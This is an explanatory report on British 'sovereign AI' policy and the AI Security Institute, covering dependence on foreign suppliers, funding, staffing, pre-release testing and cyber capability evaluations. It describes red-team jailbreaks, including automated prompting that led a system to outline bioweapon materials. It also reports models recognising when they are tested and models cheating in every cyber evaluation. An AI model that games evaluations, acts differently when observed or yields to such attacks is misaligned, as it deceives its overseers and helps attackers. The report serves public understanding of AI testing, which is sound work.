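# Sovereign AI in the United Kingdom: national capability, safety research and dependence on foreign model providers

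## What "sovereign AI" means in Britain, and what Britain gets from abroad

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to make its own choices about artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers anything from owning the whole supply chain, including power stations, to being able to test and run models that others have built. Britain is unusual because its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time), but no company based in the country controls one. Google DeepMind comes closest. Its founders set it up in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Some of the teams behind Google's Gemini models still work at King's Cross, as the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in a debate on 10 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). However, the American parent company decides who may use Gemini and on what terms.

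A model is in practice a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, which is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning specialised processors and time on them. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough compute can run these open-weight models without the developer's help. Other models, including the leading American ones, are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private and customers can use the model only through the developer's own service or a partner's.

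### Who supplies Britain, layer by layer

*Sovereign AI*, by the Accenture researchers Singh and Sengupta (2025), notes that American firms design most of the advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Britain's best asset in hardware is Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs run almost every smartphone and a growing number of AI servers. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2026) said that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier.

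Organisations that do not own such machines rent them as cloud services. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon Web Services has 40 to 50 per cent of the British cloud market and Microsoft 30 per cent. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, cited those findings in the March debate and added that Crown Hosting, the supposed sovereign alternative, hosts only 4 per cent of the government's legacy services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy until July 2026, reported in its one-year summary of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that capacity for AI work rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. An exaFLOP here is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index by the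 Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which concluded that countries building data centres to escape American clouds mostly move their exposure to another layer of American technology.

All 50 of the top-ranked models in the same index come from the United States or China. The House of Lords Library (2026) cites a Forbes list of the 50 most promising private AI firms, of which 44 are American and one, the video-avatar maker Synthesia, is British. Onwurah told MPs that Britain has no large language model of its own. Narayan answered by pointing to Wayve, which makes AI for self-driving cars, and to British companies that build models for science and robotics. These are strengths, but no ministry could use these models in place of a general-purpose one.

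Applications are the software through which a nurse or a tax official uses a model. The Commons committee found much of the public sector dependent on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon and the American data company Palantir, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this. Onwurah said that every AI model now going into the public sector is proprietary, and that three quarters of NHS trusts' development teams do not use open-source approaches. She also raised an indirect dependence, citing reports that Palantir's defence work in Britain serves largely to bring in models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. The US government had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and she asked whether Palantir would now break British workflows that relied on Anthropic.

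Expertise is in better supply. DSIT counts 200,000 people on AI-related higher education programmes. The difficulty comes when companies grow. A Lords committee warned in November 2025 that Britain was becoming an "incubator economy", with four of the world's top ten universities but only three of its top 100 industrial research spenders.

Other countries come to Britain for evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and what harm it could help with. Kendall said that AISI had tested and verified Anthropic's claims about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, and that many governments wanted to work with Britain on such questions. The institute's staff and methods are British, but the closed models it tests are foreign, and it can test them only if their developers agree to give it access, which no law requires them to do.

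### Training, running and judging a model

A minister who promises sovereign AI may mean the ability to train a frontier model, to run a model without its supplier's consent, or to judge a model independently. The costs of these abilities differ by a factor of about a hundred. The figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who give those for running and judging a model only as orders of magnitude.

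| Ability | What it takes | Cost | Who can still obstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Chips, power, data, experienced researchers | Over $1 billion for a single large training run by 2027 | Chip suppliers and their governments |
| Run a model without consent | Weights in hand, domestic compute, engineers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chip suppliers, when the machines need replacing |
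| Judge a model | Skilled testers, good tests, access to the model | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The developer, if the model is closed |

The training run is only part of the initial cost. A cluster of 100,000 processors, the typical size for frontier AI in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts.

If a hospital uses a closed American model to draft discharge letters, its doctors can judge the model for that job by checking a sample of letters against the patients' notes, but the hospital cannot keep the model running once the supplier withdraws it. If the hospital then installs an open-weight model on its own machines, no foreign company or government can switch it off, but the hospital cannot judge the model if nobody on the staff has the time or skill to test it. The hospital could not have trained either model. Switching to a British-trained model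 would not remove the need for testing, because without it the hospital would still have to rely on the developer's claims about the model's quality.

Storing hospital records in Britain does not secure control of the software that processes them. In TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty*, the chief executive of the AI vendor Prem AI, who has a commercial interest in the argument, points out that a hospital could keep every record in a British data centre and still rely on software that only the original provider can operate or modify. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, a rule that data must stay in the country, from data sovereignty, which requires control of the technology that stores and processes it.

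Data stored in Britain can still reach foreign authorities, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the American government require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent. In a March 2026 written answer quoted by the House of Lords Library, DSIT minister Ian Murray said his department had made no central assessment of what the Act means for British government data. He added that an earlier decision to allow certain data transfers to the United States had included a review of American laws on access to data.

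### Chokepoints

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the usual terms for this kind of exposure. Many worldwide networks run through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman were describing the messaging system that banks use and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI, treating a handful of products and the cloud services that run them as the hub.

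The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data held by American providers, even when it is stored abroad. The standard example of the United States cutting off a service is Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft maintains that it never suspended services to the court itself. A case involving AI followed in June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers who used those models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. A second cloud contract for the same closed model would therefore not have protected them.

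Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy is "highly sceptical" that Washington would deliberately cut Britain off from American models. American developers also have good reason to resist such a move, since they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. The June order weakens that reassurance, because it overrode the developer's commercial interest and Britain lost the models despite having no dispute with the United States over them. Open-weight models offer some protection, since no foreign government can recall weights already on British machines. But Chinese companies now lead in releasing them, and Beijing could hold back the next generation.

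### Competing definitions

British ministers have used the word "sovereign" for years without settling what it means. Murray told the Commons committee that digital sovereignty had no single internationally recognised definition and that DSIT was working on one. Onwurah said her committee had heard no more about it by the March debate.

Kendall gave the fullest ministerial account of sovereign AI on 28 April 2026, at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Some countries, she said, want to build everything from energy to applications, while others want institutions and rules that fit their national culture. She rejected isolation and defined sovereignty for Britain as reducing excessive dependence and increasing resilience in national priorities, to gain control and leverage over what matters most. She said leverage came from being a "keystone" of the world's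 technology, a partner others cannot do without. She proposed to achieve this by backing British AI companies and working more closely with other middle powers.

This approach is sensible because it starts from what a country of Britain's size could do, but leverage works through bargaining, which takes time. If a supplier withdraws a model, Arm's importance to the chip industry may help Britain regain access some weeks later, but it will not keep a hospital's software working in the meantime.

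Narayan also defines sovereignty as strategic leverage, enough to ensure "ongoing access to critical inputs" and to meet the country's economic and security objectives. He describes three steps towards it: getting enough of the inputs, above all chips; buying them from several suppliers to gain bargaining power; and building British capability in critical parts. On this account, an American-owned data centre in Britain counts as a step towards sovereignty. When Onwurah asked whether a large language model needs to be British, he said there was no binary answer. He acknowledged that Britain might have to develop some capability in small models or in distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

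Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on the same committee, proposed a much stricter test in the March debate, defining sovereign technology as something a foreign power could not switch off. Few of the services described above would pass. At the other extreme, the consultancy Public Digital bases its definition on the capacity to make informed choices. Onwurah objected that, by that standard, choosing between Amazon and Microsoft would count as exercising sovereignty.

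Trade bodies tend to focus on the customer's control over AI rather than the nation's. Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, the industry body for open technology, wants governments to concentrate on opening technology up instead of policing where it comes from. Her members would gain from such a policy, but the argument has force, since customers who can inspect and modify software depend less on its supplier. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* finds the same emphasis across industry. Companies mostly use "sovereign AI" to mean that an organisation controls its own systems and can avoid dependence on one vendor, which a bank could achieve even in a country with no national AI capability.

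Academic critics complain that the term is elastic. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on earlier work by Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel, note that people have used it for everything from full self-sufficiency to a preference in procurement. They therefore ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer, and at what cost. Stanford HAI warns that limited control over dependencies preserves flexibility but may create a false sense of security, because the vendors keep the strategic leverage. This warning applies directly to the ministers' version.

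Singh and Sengupta go further and try to put the continuum into mathematics. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), and add the scores up with weights that reflect the government's priorities. The score for models is the interesting one:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, with a ceiling of 1

Here x is spending on models, a is how efficiently that money turns into capability, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Each extra pound spent on models buys less than the last. If either data or compute is close to zero, the final term is too, and the country's control over models depends on that spending alone. Singh and Sengupta say that control is then hard to achieve in practice, although in the formula enough money would still bring the score close to 1. A separate part of the calculation sets openness to the outside world at the point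 where a little more would add as much risk as benefit. The scheme clarifies the trade-offs, but it cannot settle the dispute over what "sovereign AI" means, because choosing the weights involves choosing a definition. It has no separate score for the ability to test models, and it treats exposure to foreigners as a risk that rises smoothly, although access to a model can end all at once if it is withdrawn.

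### How Britain got here

- **2023.** Rishi Sunak's government creates DSIT and a taskforce on frontier AI, which becomes the AI Safety Institute in November.
- **13 January 2025.** The government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, as UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) records. Ministers want Britain to be an AI "maker" and not a "taker".
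- **February 2025.** The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **2025.** DSIT sets up the Sovereign AI Unit under the venture capitalist James Wise, according to the OECD's entry on the *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026).
- **16 April 2026.** Kendall launches the unit's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for British companies.
- **July 2026.** The Commons science committee reports that the government has "no coherent strategic framework" for using British science to advance its wider aims, and calls for an AI sovereignty strategy, according to SCL's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026). Later that month Andy Burnham succeeds Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolishes DSIT.

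The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists how departmental responsibilities were reassigned. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services, and AISI. Science and innovation moved to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department. Lord Vallance, the former science minister, chairs a new AI Taskforce that works alongside the prime minister. Narayan became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend cabinet. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the same two departments jointly govern the Sovereign AI Fund.

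AI is therefore now represented in cabinet but no longer has its own department. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, calls the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She argues that DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's own digital services, whereas Narayan now answers to two departments, neither of which runs those services. Computer Weekly reported that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the Lords such a reorganisation would take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, and asked whether AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit could keep up their momentum. Ruth Anderson, speaking for the government, pointed to the new minister.

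## The AI Security Institute: money, staff and how a model is tested

The AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report that The Indian Express also ran, Sunak recalls them telling him that AI was improving ever faster, that it would affect the state, the labour market and national security, and that even they had not expected such speed. His government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce that year. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit of world leaders and AI companies, it turned the taskforce into what was then called the AI Safety Institute. By 5 February 2024, the institute had hired 23 researchers in about four months and begun testing models before release, according to one of its progress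 reports.

### A new name, a new department and new directors

Kyle announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics thought the institute's remit had narrowed. When an intelligence official became interim director that autumn, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety.

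The research programme changed less than the name. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee a system that does not). It also listed AI's influence on people's views. Its examples do not include everyday unfairness, such as a biased system in a bank or a benefits office, so the critics are right that the institute leaves a large part of "AI safety" to others.

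Since the reorganisation of July 2026, the institute has sat alongside No. 10 in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. This brings the testers closer to the prime minister than they were at DSIT but does not make them independent of him. The institute has always been a directorate inside a department, with no statute of its own, so a prime minister can move or reshape it without an Act of Parliament.

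Its leadership changed in the same months. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had left in 2025 to run AI policy at DSIT. Adam Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

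Within about ten weeks, the institute had changed department and director and lost its chief technology officer, just as the White House was asking American developers to withhold new models from it. There was some continuity, as Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce and Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute, remained its chair.

### Money and compute

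The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, with long-term commitments. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, says the government awarded the institute £240 million in 2025. That would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year, so the two figures are consistent with a multi-year settlement, although the institute itself gives only the annual figure. The Indian Express puts the government's backing at £360 million, which presumably includes earlier funding.

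Either way, the institute can plan several years ahead. Its funding of about $88 million a year is within the range that Woodward and Rogoyski estimate a national ability to judge models would cost. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute, through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national network of AI supercomputers, and the programme to build a larger machine. This access matters most for open-weight models and the institute's own experiments, because closed models normally run on their developers' machines even when outsiders test them, however much compute Britain has.

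### Hiring from the companies

In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff at the institute, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

Pay does not explain why such people come. Below the senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. The AI Security Institute's advertisement for its top job, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500, so the director may earn little more than a well-paid researcher. The Indian Express reports that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some call a "tour of duty". The institute could not match those offers even if the rules let it, because paying 100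 people £1 million each would cost more than its entire annual budget. At £145,000 each, their salaries would take less than a quarter of it.

The institute can offer researchers other benefits, including possible access to unreleased models from several rival companies, where a researcher at an AI company sees only that company's, and the chance to brief ministers on them. Its compute and long-term funding make serious research possible. The institute also had to learn to hire at roughly the speed of a company, which required the civil service's regulator to relax its usual procedure.

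Civil servants normally win their posts through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that this was difficult for the institute because the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The institute approached the commission in 2024, and the two piloted "Class Approvals". Under these, the commission approves a type of role and a way of filling it, including technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute can then hire a small number of people within those limits.

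The commission monitors the hires, and it increased the allowance after the institute showed that it was following the conditions. It publishes the exemptions it approves for more senior posts and has since extended the method to other public bodies. The institute may also hire people who do not meet the usual nationality requirements, according to its job advertisements. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the institute's red team, the group that plays the attacker in tests.

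The commission describes exemptions as a way to obtain specialist skills for a fixed period. People hired this way eventually leave, so the institute has to keep recruiting to maintain its staff numbers. Some will go back to the companies whose models they tested. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, which removed an obvious conflict of interest at considerable cost to himself. A tester's hope of a future job is harder to deal with. Still, a government that refused to hire from the companies would have very few people able to do the work.

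### How a pre-release test works

The institute can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees to give it access. DSIT reported in July 2026 that the institute had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. Developers still decide what to provide, and the form of access determines what the institute can learn from a test.

| Form of access | What testers can examine | What it leaves unknown |
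|---|---|---|
| The ordinary service | The product with all its safeguards working, as a customer meets it | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| A version with safeguards switched off | The most harmful help the model is able to give | How hard an outsider would find it to obtain that help |
| Visible reasoning | The text a model writes while working towards an answer, including signs that it has recognised a test | Whether that text faithfully reflects how the model reached the answer |
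| Information about the safeguards | What the filters look for, and so where to attack them | How long an attacker without this information would need |

A thorough test would use all four. Accounts differ on how much the institute gets. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The Indian Express reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained and created. Both may be true if companies explain their safety measures but keep their training methods secret. In that case, testers would know the model mainly by its behaviour and could not trace a dangerous ability back to the data or training step that produced it.

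There are two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model could help someone to do, for example in chemistry, biology or hacking. One cyber test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person 20 hours. Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to obtain help that the model should refuse. A developer needs both results, because weak safeguards on a model that can give little help with chemistry are less worrying than slightly better safeguards on a model that could guide a weapons programme.

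Davies's team tested the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and took about six hours to obtain hacking advice that the chatbot should have withheld, according to The Indian Express. The newspaper does not specify whether the product was already on sale. In another session, on a system that the newspaper agreed not to name, four testers asked for the ingredients of a biological weapon, and the system refused. They then used their own program to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually listed the materials and equipment and described the method.

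Automation matters because a model that refuses a request in one wording may grant it in another. A program can try thousands of wordings in an afternoon, compared with dozens for people.

The six hours the team took to break the safeguards are more informative than the fact that it broke them. Davies and his colleagues have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, so the existence of a gap hardly distinguishes one model from another. The time and skill an attack requires are a better measure, because a safeguard that withstands specialists for weeks will stop most criminals. A short test can therefore prove that a safeguard is weak but can give only modest evidence that it is strong. The length of a test depends partly on the developer, because the law does not entitle the institute to a minimum period with a model, and a company close to a launch has little reason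 to wait.

The institute is also studying whether models recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently as a result. If they do, good behaviour in the laboratory is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, and testers have to make their tasks look like ordinary work.

The team sends its results to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told the newspaper. In principle the testers can then attack the repaired version to check the fix. The institute may also brief the security agencies, and it publishes some of what it learns. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, six days after the company announced it. No other government body outside the United States had access to Mythos, so outside experts who wanted an independent view relied heavily on those findings. The institute may have started testing before the announcement,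 so the work could have taken longer than six days.

The institute keeps much else private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is justified, because criminals could use a published method for defeating a safeguard until the developer fixed the flaw. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much good the tests do.

### Did the tests change the products?

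The usual measures of the institute's success count its activity and don't show whether any model became safer. DSIT, for example, cited the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a testing platform that others use, and tests of over 30 advanced models.

The vulnerabilities that developers have fixed provide better evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 27 March, Narayan (2026) said the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with identifying dozens. Davies likewise says that when his team reports a weakness, the company responds and the safeguards get stronger. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025)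 made a similar claim that December.

The tests have probably led developers to change products before customers used them, but it is harder to establish how much those changes mattered. Ministers and testers both have an interest in presenting the tests as effective, and Narayan's answer includes no specific flaw, repair or second test confirming that a repair worked. Developers' own red teams might also have found some of the same weaknesses a little later. The institute keeps finding serious gaps in new models, which suggests that the repairs fix particular flaws but not the underlying weakness. A yearly count of flaws reported, flaws fixed and fixes that survived a second attack would resolve much of this uncertainty without giving attackers useful information.

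The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* goes further, saying that the findings help companies consider risk when they make deployment decisions. Davies and Narayan describe repairs, but neither mentions a release that a British finding delayed or stopped.

### What the institute cannot do

The institute has no legal power to demand a model. It also cannot block a release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, pointed out in September 2026. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee found British regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop those that pose unacceptable risks. The developer has the final say if it and the institute disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough.

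The institute is also limited in what it can make public. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint, and it depends on continued access to companies whose secrets it holds. Staff raise concerns about new systems in private.

The institute has no right to be told about accidents. In March 2026 a parliamentary question asked what mechanisms gave it systematic information about incidents involving AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supply. Narayan replied that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing", and mentioned no duty to report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ.

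### Is it still fit for purpose?

In October, Taylor (2026) raised this question in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in Parliament's magazine, The House. She credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but thought its position was delicate as calls for regulation grew louder. The White House had just shown how fragile the institute's position was. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, argue that its operating model is built around early access and so depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. Access returned after 17 days, but they think the institute can no longer take it for granted.

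The institute relies on companies' goodwill for permission to test their next models, which could also lead it to soften its criticism of their current ones. The published results show no sign of this, and they report flaws in every leading model. But any softening would be easiest in the unpublished findings, which readers cannot see.

Ministers present the voluntary arrangement as an achievement. Westminster Brief recorded a minister telling the Lords in June 2026 that the institute gets early access because developers respect it. In August, ITPro's *Reports* quoted Narayan calling that access "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States. This defence is partly right, because good testers do give companies useful information, and companies have cooperated with this institute more than with most. However, the interruption in September came from the White House, and developers'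 respect for British testers did not prevent it. A British statute might not have prevented it either, because the companies would still have had to weigh a British legal duty against the wishes of their own government.

In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised a different failure. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, she told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Her example shows how little a testing body protects the public when the harm lies outside its main research or the developer chooses to release the model anyway, though it does not show that the institute tested Grok for this harm and missed it.

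Another complaint is that the institute never tells the public whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It can report that a team broke a safeguard in six hours, but it does not say whether six hours is acceptable, and no minister has set a standard for judging that. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that MPs on the business committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Sunak, who created the institute, told the New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The institute now does some of the testing, but companies still set the thresholds.

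The committee would instead have ministers decide what risks society should accept, the institute supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the limits. Keeping enforcement out of the institute makes sense, since a company is likely to show less of an unfinished model to a body that can fine it or ban the product. Developers might still hold back, knowing that the institute's evidence could reach the regulator.

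The government has moved some way towards its critics. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the DSIT minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a general-purpose model, which may be dangerous before anyone has decided what to use it for. By August 2026 Narayan was telling Reuters that he would consider a law requiring testing before release if circumstances changed, though he warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism".

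Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute rely less on early access. They suggest that it set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, lead research on problems such as tracing what AI agents have done, and help British testing firms become trusted suppliers. Much of this work could continue if an American developer withdrew access. But ministers would need to widen the institute's remit, and the work would compete for the time of the same hundred or so specialists.

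## What the institute's cyber tests have measured

Since 2023, the AI Security Institute has tested how well frontier models can hack. Some tests are separate tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. Others take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack in which each step depends on the ones before. Developers also publish their own cyber results, so the institute's tests are worth their cost only if Britain learns something more from them.

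### How long a task a model can finish

The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the four difficulty levels of the 70 tasks that the institute uses for comparisons over time. The easiest tasks suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The eight hardest typically require at least ten years' experience. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks, one step up from the easiest, rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the UK government. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was averaging 71.4 per cent on the most difficult set and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, Digital Today reported.

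Percentages like these depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose, so the institute also expresses a model's ability as a length of time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets out the method. The institute assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and calculates the 80 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The figure is the time a human expert would take, and the model may be much faster or slower.

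To measure the pace of progress, the institute fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 the institute estimated d at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon grows a little less than threefold in a year at the slower rate, and nearly sixfold at the faster. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to eight hours, a full working day, in more than three years at the slower rate or just under two at the faster.

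Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, then did substantially better than either curve predicted. The institute said it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Other groups' tests on different tasks give similar results. The institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, an American research non-profit that tests models on software engineering. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. Lyptus used a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80, so its time horizons are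 not comparable with the institute's, but its doubling time is a useful outside check on the trend's direction and rough speed.

The tasks have become too easy for the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. From such results, the institute can tell that a model's horizon is longer than the tasks in the suite, but not how much longer. It can calculate a horizon at all only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). Without the limit, the best models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The institute's later work on test budgets, summarised in AISI's list of posts, found that a higher limit also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. The doubling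 time therefore depends partly on the test conditions, so a minister who quotes it should state them too.

Test scores can also overstate a model's skill. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can pass a task without having the skill it was meant to measure, so testers have to read the records of the runs as well as the scores.

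### The Last Ones

The best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. The American security company SpecterOps helped design and build the institute's early ranges, according to the institute's testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

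Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, never finished the range. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures published that March by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on computer security. In eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per full attempt, but none had finished it. In April, Mythos Preview finished it in three of its ten attempts.

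| Model | Complete runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested first | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, as first published | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, as published in May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals show the success rates that are reasonably consistent with the test results. They were calculated with Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, and are very wide. The later version of Mythos Preview appears to be twice as good as the earlier one, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Ten runs are too few to rank GPT-5.5 against either version. The runs do show that some models can now finish the range, which matters more than the ranking to a government deciding whether to warn businesses.

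The average number of steps compares models better, because each run contributes a score out of 32 instead of a pass or fail. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

"The Last Ones" leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. No security staff are watching, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers deliberately left a route to the goal. The lack of defenders is a serious omission because the models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect, as the NCSC noted in March. Success on this range is good evidence that a model could attack a small, badly defended network, but little evidence that it could attack a bank with a competent security team.

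By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were almost completing the range on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. This left little room to measure further improvement, and the range was by then mainly useful for showing how far other models lagged behind.

### Kimi K3 and the lag of open-weight models

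The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or ban people who have their own copies, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. After a closed model gains a hacking ability, defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as it takes an open-weight model to gain the same ability.

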